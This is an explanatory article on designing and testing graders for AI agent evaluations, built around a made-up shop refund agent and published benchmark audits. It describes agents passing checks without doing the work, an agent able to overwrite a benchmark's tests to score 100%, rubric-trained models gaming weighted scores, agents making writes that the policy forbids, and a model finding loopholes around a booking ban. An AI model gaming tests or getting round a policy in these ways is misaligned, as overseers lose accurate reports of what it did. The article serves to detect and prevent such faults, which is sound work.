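A grader that checks the result disregards the agent's claims and lets the agent choose its own steps. Anthropic found that requiring particular tool calls in a particular order, which it describes as a common instinct, makes tests too brittle because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers didn't anticipate. For example, the shop's agent might read the policy before looking up the order, which would make no difference to the customer.

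The argument for checking steps is that a careless run can end in the right state. If an agent refunds an eligible customer without verifying who is asking, the database looks the same as after a careful run. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites a study of airline customer-service tasks by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even when the final state was correct. Mishra and colleagues likewise want evaluations of agentic RAG to cover the agent's searches, reasoning and final answer.

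These positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's own example refund test checks the database and also requires a call to the identity-verification tool. For each step, the shop can ask whether it would object to the agent skipping or reordering it even if the result was right. It would object to a skipped identity check, but not to lookups in an unusual order.

Neither program covers the agent's explanation to the customer, so a judge is useful there. A judge can also grade a conversation without a correct final state prepared in advance. Benchmarks have one for every task, but live services don't have one for new conversations, so they use judges.

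### Four graders on the same 2,160 runs

Im measured whether a judge can stand in for a check of the result. The runs came from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has tools, a database and a written policy. Im used 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents. Four graders scored every run:

- τ²-bench's own state check, which compares the final database and any required actions with an answer key
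- a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which read the transcript, including the tool calls
- the same judge with the policy document in its prompt
- a *write rule* (Im calls it the boundary evaluator), which compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one happened

When the judge graded the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state check failed, and failed only 17 that the state check passed.

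To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing any grader's verdict. The figures below are for whether the agent handled the request correctly, with the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 runs:

| Grader | Agreed with people | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State check | 82% | 7% | 11% |
| Write rule | 77% | 22% | 2% |
| Judge | 58% | 40% | 2% |
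| Judge with policy | 62% | 38% | 0% |

The most serious errors involved forbidden writes, which are changes to the database that the policy didn't allow. In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation that couldn't be cancelled under the policy. The agent cancelled it, the conversation ended politely and the judge passed the run. The judge passed all 11 forbidden writes in the labelled sample.

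The judge had received shortened transcripts, so Im repeated the test with complete ones and added two stronger models:

| Judge | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |

The policy document barely affected the weaker judges. It made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter about everything, so it caught all the forbidden writes but also failed most of the runs that people considered fully correct. A developer who tested that judge only on bad runs would have missed those wrongly failed runs.

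Im reports that the write rule caught all 11 forbidden writes, but the definition of a forbidden write made this almost certain. A run counted as one if the annotators judged the decision wrong and the agent had made a change that the answer key didn't expect, which is exactly the kind of change the rule detects. A fairer test uses the 53 runs in which the annotators found anything wrong with the decision to change the database or leave it alone. The state check caught 40 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, the write rule 24 and GPT-4.1 mini between 6 and 9. Most of the runs that the rule missed contained a change that was due but had the wrong content or timing. For the shop, that could be a refund of the wrong amount.

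The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on a weak judge that reads transcripts, but weaker evidence for the write rule. All the judges came from one company, and newer ones may do better. Still, the rule costs almost nothing to run, and no judge scored significantly higher than it on task correctness.

Applying the rule does require knowing whether a change is due. Im suggests that a live service could specify this for each type of request. "Refund request" would be too broad a type for the shop, because only some customers who ask for a refund are entitled to one. A program could usually work out whether a refund is due from the delivery date, but not when the customer says the item arrived damaged.

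Grading whether the agent followed the policy as a whole was harder. None of the four graders did better than a rule that called every run compliant. Im and the colleague also struggled to grade it consistently, with a kappa of only 0.31 between them even after they had met to agree on the criterion.

One improvement is to give the judge more than the agent's account. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gave three judges each transcript together with the results of the benchmark's own tests, and instructed them to distinguish tests the agent had planned from checks it had run. The shop could add the order's refund record to the judge's prompt, which should expose an agent that announces a refund it never issued. This would help less with forbidden writes. Im's judges already had the call that cancelled the reservation, but failed to recognise that the policy forbade it.

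### Good work that fails the check

A state check works only if somebody has specified the right final state. τ²-bench's airline policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and the answer key expects the agent to refuse them. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the model lost marks by finding two ways around the ban. It could cancel the booking and rebook for the dates the customer wanted, or upgrade the customer to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then change the flight.

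Anthropic made a version of the airline tasks that fixed these loopholes and several other faults. On this version, Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, while another model, Sonnet 4.5, rose from 70.0% to 77.4%. The two models had looked equal on the original tasks but were ten points apart on the corrected ones.

Whether the original grader was wrong about the loopholes is debatable. Anthropic's guide to evaluations calls the agent's solution better for the user, but the system card says that it reached an outcome the policy "was designed to prevent". An airline that bans changes would probably want the grader to fail the run. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that no route to a change was acceptable, the model stopped using the loopholes. Changing the instructions was therefore the better fix, because a grader shouldn't enforce a rule that the agent never received.

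The tasks in METR's time-horizon benchmark that penalised agents for following instructions had the same kind of fault. The benchmark estimates how long a task an agent can complete, measured by how long it would take a person. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the benchmark from 170 to 228 tasks, removing 15 tasks and updating 53.

As with CORE-Bench, faulty tasks matter more as agents improve. METR (2026) considers measuring the length of task at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. This would require far fewer than 1% of the tasks to be faulty. If 2% were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and the estimated task length would be zero for every model. The shop would have the same problem if it required a 99% pass rate before release. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, the cause is more likely to be a broken task than an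 incapable model.

A grader that checks steps can reject good work because its record is incomplete. Im also tested a verifier, a model that reviewed each change to the database before the agent made it. In one retail run, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing confirmed the order's status. The status was at character 950 of a tool's output, but the verifier received only the first 800 characters. The agent never made the change, but the judge passed the run because the conversation was polite.

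### Passing without doing the task

Other faults let an agent pass without doing any work. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, and 6% of the retail tasks. The tasks it passed involve requests that the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader accepts any run that leaves the database unchanged. An agent that printed the entire database did slightly better, passing 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because in some tasks the grader also checks whether the reply contains a short piece of text.

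The main weakness of grading results alone is that a well-informed refusal and no work at all leave the database in the same state. For the five-week customer, the shop therefore also needs to check that the agent looked up the order, for example by finding a log entry, and that it told the customer why no refund was due. For an eligible customer, the refund record is much stronger evidence, because an agent that does nothing can't create one.

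WebArena, a benchmark of web browser tasks, had flawed checks on agents' answers. Its substring check looked only for the right answer, so a reply could pass even if the rest of it was irrelevant. For tasks with no valid answer, its model judge accepted an empty reply. The judge also accepted 45 minutes plus 8 as the time to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, though the reference answer was 63 minutes in total. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

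Some checks of the environment are really keyword checks. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack web applications. For one kind of attack, the agent has to make the database run a SLEEP command and measure the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the word "SLEEP", so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. That fault inflated performance by 32.5%.

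Unit tests can be too weak in the same way. SWE-bench Verified includes a fault in seaborn, a Python plotting library, which mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to two variables. The project's test covered only data in which both variables had missing values in the same rows. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each variable separately and raised an error if the two then had different lengths. The patch passed the test, although it would raise an error whenever only one variable had a missing value.

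Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found incorrect patches passing on about 5% of the benchmark's tasks. The effect on the leaderboard is less clear, because they report that 24% of the top 50 positions were wrong in their main text but give a figure of 40.9% in their appendix. Better tests would still not measure some qualities of the code, such as readability. Anthropic's example for a coding agent therefore adds a quality rubric and programs that scan the code for errors and security faults.

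An agent may also be able to change the tests. SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that agents could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace every test with one that always passed and score 100% without completing a single task. A grader should run from a place that the agent has no permission to change.

### Tests that cover only one side

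Even an accurate grader can reward bad behaviour if every task calls for the same action. Anthropic warns, for example, that this can produce an agent that searches the web for almost everything. Its team therefore included both questions that need a search, such as those about the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

The shop would face the same problem with refunds. An agent that refunds everyone would score 100% if all the test customers were eligible, as would an agent that refuses everyone if none were. With 50 eligible and 50 ineligible customers, both agents would score 50%. With 90 eligible and 10 ineligible, the agent that refunds everyone would still score 90%, so the shop should report results for the two groups separately.

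Without a verifier or other safeguards, the agents in Im's study made forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline runs but only 0.8% of retail runs. Im suggests this may be because few retail tasks require a refusal. A team that tested the same agents only on the retail tasks might have concluded that they almost never broke the rules.

### Runs that nobody graded

Sometimes the grader and the tasks are sound enough, but the grader doesn't run. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found this on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with both a benchmark-specific harness, Tool-Calling, and one meant for any task, Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist trailed Tool-Calling by 13 points. A reader could easily have concluded that general-purpose agents are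 worse at customer service.

τ-bench calculates a score only when a conversation formally ends. This happens if the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sent a closing message and quit without waiting for a reply. The grader then never ran, and HAL stored the run as a failure. In all, τ-bench graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs and 51% of the Generalist's.

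Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own rule to every run. The Generalist's score rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that a run passes by leaving the database unchanged, so the corrected score has the weakness that Zhu and colleagues found. The comparison is still fair because Tool-Calling had benefited from the same rule. On tasks that required a change, the Generalist's score rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and all 23 newly passed runs contained the required change.

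Optimising against the uncorrected score could have done more harm than a wrong ranking. Transferring a customer to a human triggered grading, while sending a closing message usually led to a score of zero. An optimiser could therefore have raised the Generalist's score by making it transfer more customers, including those it could have helped without a transfer.

HAL's records would also have misled anyone who wanted to grade the agents' steps. τ-bench determines the correct final state by running the reference solution through the same software that the agent used, and this run added the reference actions to the agent's list. Liu found such actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools at all, yet the list contained the complete reference solution. A program checking for the required calls would have passed all 58 runs.

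HAL's maintainers confirmed both problems and added warnings to the leaderboard within five weeks, but left the archived records unchanged. Liu recommends publishing every score with the share of runs that reached the grader, and labelling each recorded action with whoever took it.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026), another test of agents, separates runs that failed from runs that never started or were cut short by a technical fault. If it still can't score a run after repeating it, it reports two totals, one counting the run as a failure and the other as a success. For the Generalist, this would have given a range of roughly 0.30 to 0.79. Tool-Calling's published score of about 0.43 falls within that range, so the leaderboard had no basis for ranking one harness above the other.

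## Building a grader and testing it before optimising

The keyword check gave its lowest score to a helpful reply about the broken headphones, so the shop needs a different grader for that customer. At 40 days, the customer is too late for a refund but still under warranty. The assistant is now an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. The design below is a made-up example that nobody has run, but most of its parts come from published benchmarks.

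### From one sentence to a list of checks

The grader's design starts from what the reply must achieve. After reading it, the customer should be able to send the headphones in for a free repair without writing to the shop again, and should not expect a refund. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, recommends defining what a test should measure and then measuring only that. By that standard, the grader gives no credit for a friendly tone unless it changes what the customer does next.

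The right action differs between customers, so the returns manager writes an answer key for each test question. For example, one customer's headphones failed after 14 months, too late for a refund or a free repair.

*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) classifies the criteria for grading agents along four axes: evaluation surface, verification mechanism, scoring semantics and criterion origin. The shop can list its criteria in a table with one column for each axis. A *gate* is a requirement that sets the whole score to 0 if the reply fails it.

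| Requirement | Where the grader looks | Who checks | How it counts | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund or other change that the policy forbids | Database | Code | Gate | Policy |
| The cited policy page exists, and the assistant retrieved it | Reply and tool log | Code | Gate | Transcripts |
| The reply offers the right remedy and no other | Reply | Model, then code | Gate | Transcripts |
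| Nothing in the reply contradicts the policy | Reply and policy | Model | Gate | Policy |
| Says what to do next | Reply | Model | 3 points | Customer's goal |
| Says what to enclose, if the customer must post something | Reply | Model | 2 points | Customer's goal |
| Gives the reason for refusing a refund | Reply | Model | 1 point | Returns manager |
| Tone, and anything the list leaves out | Whole conversation | People | Not in the score | – |

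The database check compares the records before and after the run, so it also catches a second refund or an exchange that nobody requested. *Navital Gym* (Bathla, 2026) uses a similar rule for support agents at an invented online shop. It also cites a banking benchmark in which 6.5% to 12.0% of sessions passed a check of the final records even though the assistant had skipped a required step or made an unrequested change. The shop's grader therefore also checks the tool log.

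### Reading the reply without giving away the answer

A judge that is given the correct remedy may mark it as present in a reply that never states it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, reduce this risk by having a model extract a value from the reply without seeing the correct value, then having a program compare the two. In their audits, this and similar precautions reduced false passes, although the questions were about images.

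For the shop, the extracting model receives the customer's message and the reply, but not the policy. It labels what the reply offers as "refund", "free repair", "neither" or "unclear". A reply that offers both a refund and a repair counts as unclear. The correct label is "free repair" for the 40-day customer and "neither" for the 14-month customer. "Unclear" never matches the answer key, so an empty reply can't pass as a refusal, as it could in some benchmarks Zhu and colleagues examined.

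The check for contradictions does need the policy. The judge has to quote both the faulty statement and the policy sentence it contradicts, and a program confirms that both quotations appear in their sources. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, similarly tests whether its judge's verdicts cite evidence that is in the output. A program can't confirm that the quoted statements conflict, but a person reviewing the verdict can quickly.

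If a code check and a judge disagree about something code can verify, the grader should use the code's result. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking agents, a criterion fails if a code check attached to it fails, regardless of the judge's verdict.

The shop also needs a rule for cases the judge can't decide. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated company, a judge can return "undecidable" and give the reason, either insufficient evidence or a vague criterion. The run then has no score until someone resolves the problem. *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, counts a run as not passing if its only problem is an ambiguous criterion.

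The stricter rule, which counts undecidable replies as failures, is safer during optimisation. Suppose 70 of 100 replies pass and 30 fail. If a new prompt makes 10 of the failures too vague to judge and the shop drops them, the pass rate rises from 70% to 78% (70 of 90) even though no reply has improved. After the search, the shop should use the judge's reasons to repair vague criteria.

### Gates and weighted sums

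The new grader calculates its score in two stages:

- If any gate fails, the score is 0.
- Otherwise, the score is 0.4 + 0.6 × (points earned ÷ points available).

Points that don't apply to a question count in neither the numerator nor the denominator, as in *Bank-World*. The starting value of 0.4 separates a correct reply with no useful details from a reply that fails a gate. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, also starts scores at 0.40 once an answer meets every mandatory criterion.

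A weighted sum would instead make the right remedy one more item on the list, worth 4 of the 10 points. The table below compares two replies to the 40-day customer under this scheme. Both pass the two code gates.

| Reply | Remedy (4) | Next step (3) | What to enclose (2) | Reason (1) | Weighted sum | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your warranty covers a free repair." | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
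| "You've missed the 30 days, but we'll refund you anyway. Post the headphones to us with your order number." | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The weighted sum ranks the reply with the false promise higher because the three easy criteria it passes outweigh the one it fails. Raising the remedy criterion to 12 points would put the replies in the right order, at 0.67 and 0.33. But an optimiser could still raise a wrong reply's score by adding postal instructions.

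A controlled experiment supports this objection to weighted sums. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics that scored answers by a weighted sum of criteria. The model's score on the same kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria never used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Shortening its answers by 42% did not change the second score. Keeping the criteria's wording but giving credit only when every criterion in a group was met recovered about a third of the loss.

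The full method in that study also rewrites each group and adds a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, well below the untrained model. Having the judge score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40% of the loss, so gates aren't the only remedy. A model, not a clinician, graded the answers against the physicians' criteria. The result is good evidence that how criteria are combined matters, but weaker evidence for any particular set of gates.

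Gates also allow the average score to rise while more replies fail. Suppose an assistant gives all 100 customers the correct remedy and nothing else, and averages 0.40. A new prompt adds the next step and what to enclose, which raises a correct reply to 0.90, but 40 of the replies now promise refunds and score zero. The average still rises to 60 × 0.90 ÷ 100, or 0.54, although the assistant has misled 40 customers. The shop should therefore report the share of replies that pass every gate as a separate number, and reject any prompt that clearly lowers it.

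Each gate adds a risk that one mistaken verdict will reduce a good reply's score to 0. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a software engineering benchmark, has a milder option called a blocker, which caps the score below full credit. The shop could use one for a reply that gives the right remedy but an out-of-date postal address. *ShellBench* is stricter and passes a task only if every criterion passes. This rule is easy to explain, but it gives an optimiser no credit for partial improvements. In reinforcement learning, if every attempt in a group fails a gate, the agent learns nothing from that group, which was also the problem with exact match.

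### Six replies with known verdicts

Before using the grader on real outputs, the shop should run it on replies whose verdicts it already knows. Steunebrink includes such control submissions among the quality checks for a benchmark. The table below lists six such replies, three of them from the earlier keyword example. The correct refusal answers the 14-month customer, and the other five answer the 40-day customer.

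Token recall needs a reference answer for each question:

- 40 days: "No refund after 30 days. Your warranty covers a free repair. Post the headphones with your receipt."
- 14 months: "No refund or free repair. Your warranty ended after one year. Our website lists paid repairs."

The keyword check looks for "refund", "30 days", "receipt" and "warranty" in the first case, and for "refund", "repair", "warranty" and "one year" in the second.

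| Control | Reply | Right verdict | Keywords | Token recall | New grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | (no text) | Fail | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Keyword list | "Please see our help pages: refund, 30 days, receipt, warranty." | Fail | 4 of 4 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Fluent false answer | "Your warranty extends the usual 30 days, so send us your receipt and we'll refund you in full." | Fail | 4 of 4 | 0.47 | 0 |
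| Wrong refusal | "Sorry, we can't refund or repair headphones after 30 days." | Fail | 2 of 4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Correct paraphrase | "It's too late to get your money back, but we'll repair them free, as we cover faults for a year. Just post them to us with your order number." | Pass | 0 of 4 | 0.40 | 1.0 |
| Correct refusal | "Sorry, we can't refund these or fix them free of charge. They're 14 months old and our cover lasts 12. You can book a paid repair on our website." | Pass | 2 of 4 | 0.44 | 1.0 |

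No pass mark on either word-based measure separates the two good replies from the four bad ones. The fluent but false answer has the highest token recall.

The keyword and recall figures are exact counts. The last column gives the scores the new grader should produce, but its actual scores depend on a model reading the replies correctly. The shop should run each control several times and fix the grader until every verdict is right.

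Every control except the empty one should come with a valid citation and an unchanged database. Otherwise the fluent false answer might score 0 just for lacking a citation, and the shop wouldn't learn whether the remedy check works.

Small edits to a good reply also make useful controls. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the weighted sum changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved it by about a point. These results showed what the reward would encourage before any training began. In the shop's version, deleting "we'll repair them free" from the correct paraphrase should reduce its score from 1.0 to 0.

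### What controls have caught, and missed

*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (2026), a guide by Ghosh and colleagues published by the AI company Hugging Face, describes an evaluation in which agents had to fit curves to the peaks in a graphene sample's spectrum and report a ratio that indicates defects. A script that only read off the peaks' heights got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the team added checks on the fitted values for each peak. According to a Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), they advise testing an evaluation before running any model on it.

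An agent can also earn partial credit by doing nothing. To prevent this, *Anchor* (2026), a method for building agent tests, sets the score to 0 on some tasks if the agent changes none of the relevant records.

Bathla ran complete control agents through the tests. A reference agent should score 100%, and agents that read nothing should solve no more than 25% of tasks. On the support tasks, an agent that always gave the most common answer solved 13%. An agent that took the right actions but replied in English to customers writing in other languages solved none. The controls also showed that one set of tax questions was weak, because an agent designed to make two careless mistakes still scored 80% on it.

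The graders still had errors after those checks. Bathla later fixed errors in the graders and tasks, which raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 264 to 315 of 321 tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 177 to 205. Even then, the payments grader rejected some right answers because Haiku had put the details one level deeper in its output than the grader checked. Accepting that layout would raise Haiku's score from 26 to 32 of 50 payment tasks. A reference agent that always uses the expected layout can't reveal this fault, so the shop should also test its grader on correct replies in several formats.

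If the same person writes the grader and its controls, both can rest on the same assumptions. *AGIBenchmark* has a second scorer recompute the expected outcomes separately and looks for cases where either scorer is too lenient or too strict. The shop could have two developers write the refund-date calculation independently. The judge still needs calibration against staff labels on ordinary replies, since you can't estimate an error rate from six controls. In *ARE-bench*, each task's author also checks every item that a trial agent fails, and revises the instructions or rubric if the failure is unfair.

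The advice to use controls rests more on experience than on experiment. Steunebrink draws on standards, surveys, security audits and experience of building benchmarks. The audits are evidence that faulty graders are common, which is a reason to test them, but they don't measure how many faults a set of controls would catch. The Hugging Face example shows that a control can find a serious flaw, but it covers only eight synthetic spectra with three runs each and doesn't compare evaluations built with and without controls. Since six controls take minutes to run, this evidence is enough to justify using them.

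### How many questions the shop needs

A correct grader can still mislead if the shop tests too few questions. Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of good replies. Both prompts answer the same questions, so what matters is how often their verdicts differ. A standard approximation is:

Questions needed ≈ 7.85 × share of questions with different verdicts ÷ (difference in pass rate)²

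The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the new prompt fixes 15% of the replies and spoils 5%, the verdicts differ on 20% of questions:

7.85 × 0.20 ÷ 0.10² = 157 questions

The shop would need labels for two replies to each question, or 314 replies in all. At two minutes per reply, that would take about ten and a half hours. Detecting a 5-point rise would require 628 questions if the verdicts still differed on 20% of them.

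Early in a project, much smaller tests can be enough. A change that fixes 35% of replies and spoils 5% takes only about 35 questions to detect, which fits Anthropic's advice to begin with 20 to 50 tasks while changes have large effects. But Bathla warns that with one run per task, a gap of 8 tasks out of 321, or 2.5 percentage points, is too small to tell two models apart.

The formula accounts only for chance. If the grader wrongly rewards one prompt's style, adding questions will only make the measurement of the wrong difference more precise. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) found that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differed by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. The shop therefore needs a second measurement that doesn't use the rubric.

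### Running the search and stopping it

The shop can divide its questions into three sets:

- 100 *development questions*, whose scores and replies the optimiser sees
- 160 *monitoring questions*, which the shop uses to decide when to stop
- 160 *final questions*, which it uses once, to compare the original prompt with the chosen one

All three sets need customers who are entitled to a remedy and customers who aren't. Variations of one question should stay in the same set, or the optimiser will in effect have had access to some of the test.

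The harness and time limits should stay fixed throughout. The Korean summary describes an audit of Terminal-Bench in which replacing the harness around the same model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The drop was smaller when agents had more time, so the time limit may have caused much of it.

The second measurement can directly test whether the reply serves the customer's goal. A reader sees the customer's message and the reply, but not the policy or the rubric, and chooses whether to post the headphones for a free repair, wait for a refund, look for a paid option or write to the shop again. A program compares that choice with the answer key. A model from a different company can act as the reader for each new prompt, while staff do the final test without knowing which prompt produced which reply. The model reader may miss the same problems as the judge, so staff should repeat some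 of its readings during the search.

An invented run might produce these results on the monitoring questions:

| Prompt | Grader score | Replies passing every gate | Readers choosing the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 70% | 66% |
| Version 1 | 0.61 | 76% | 73% |
| Version 2 | 0.69 | 81% | 78% |
| Version 3 | 0.75 | 83% | 76% |
| Version 4 | 0.81 | 86% | 69% |

If the reader's results differ between two versions on 20% of the 160 questions, the difference has a margin of error of about 7 points (1.96 × √(0.20 ÷ 160)). The shop can use that figure in a rule it writes down before the search begins:

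- Reject a version if its gate pass rate falls by more than the margin of error.
- Stop if the grader's score is rising but the reader's result is more than 7 points below its best, and return to the version with the best reader result.
- Stop if three new versions in a row raise the grader's score without improving the reader's best result.

Version 3 scores 2 points below version 2, which could be chance, so the search continues while someone reads version 3's replies. Version 4 scores 9 points below version 2, so the shop stops the search and goes back to version 2. The 7-point limit comes from the sample size, while the limit of three versions is a judgement about how much computing to risk.

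By then, the grader's score had gone up at every step. The most likely way to find out why the readers did worse is to sort the development questions by how much their scores rose and read the replies to those that rose most. In these replies, the free repair may now come after a long paragraph on packaging. In the medical experiment, one answer from the model trained on a weighted sum first mentioned calling 911 after 2,165 characters. An answer like that will pass a criterion that only checks whether the reply mentions something.

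The transcripts of failed runs need reading too. In the Hugging Face example, one model failed 13 runs. Eleven of those produced no result file, and the other two had a bad fit. Both kinds of failure got the same score, and a developer could tell them apart only by reading the transcripts. A developer who looked only at the scores might have tried to teach the model more about curve fitting.

If the shop finds an exploit, it should add the reply to its controls, repair the grader and re-score every version, including the original. Bathla re-scored in this way after fixing the graders and treats the old and new scores as not comparable. The search can then restart from version 2.

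Choosing the version with the best reader result partly rewards luck, so version 2's 78% is probably a little too high. Yu and colleagues have the same problem, because they saved checkpoints every 100 training steps and reported the one with the best average on the same 15 benchmarks. They did the same for the competing method, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but both scores may be inflated. The shop avoids this by comparing version 2 with the original on the final questions. If staff find no improvement there, it should keep the original prompt, even if the grader's score rose a lot.
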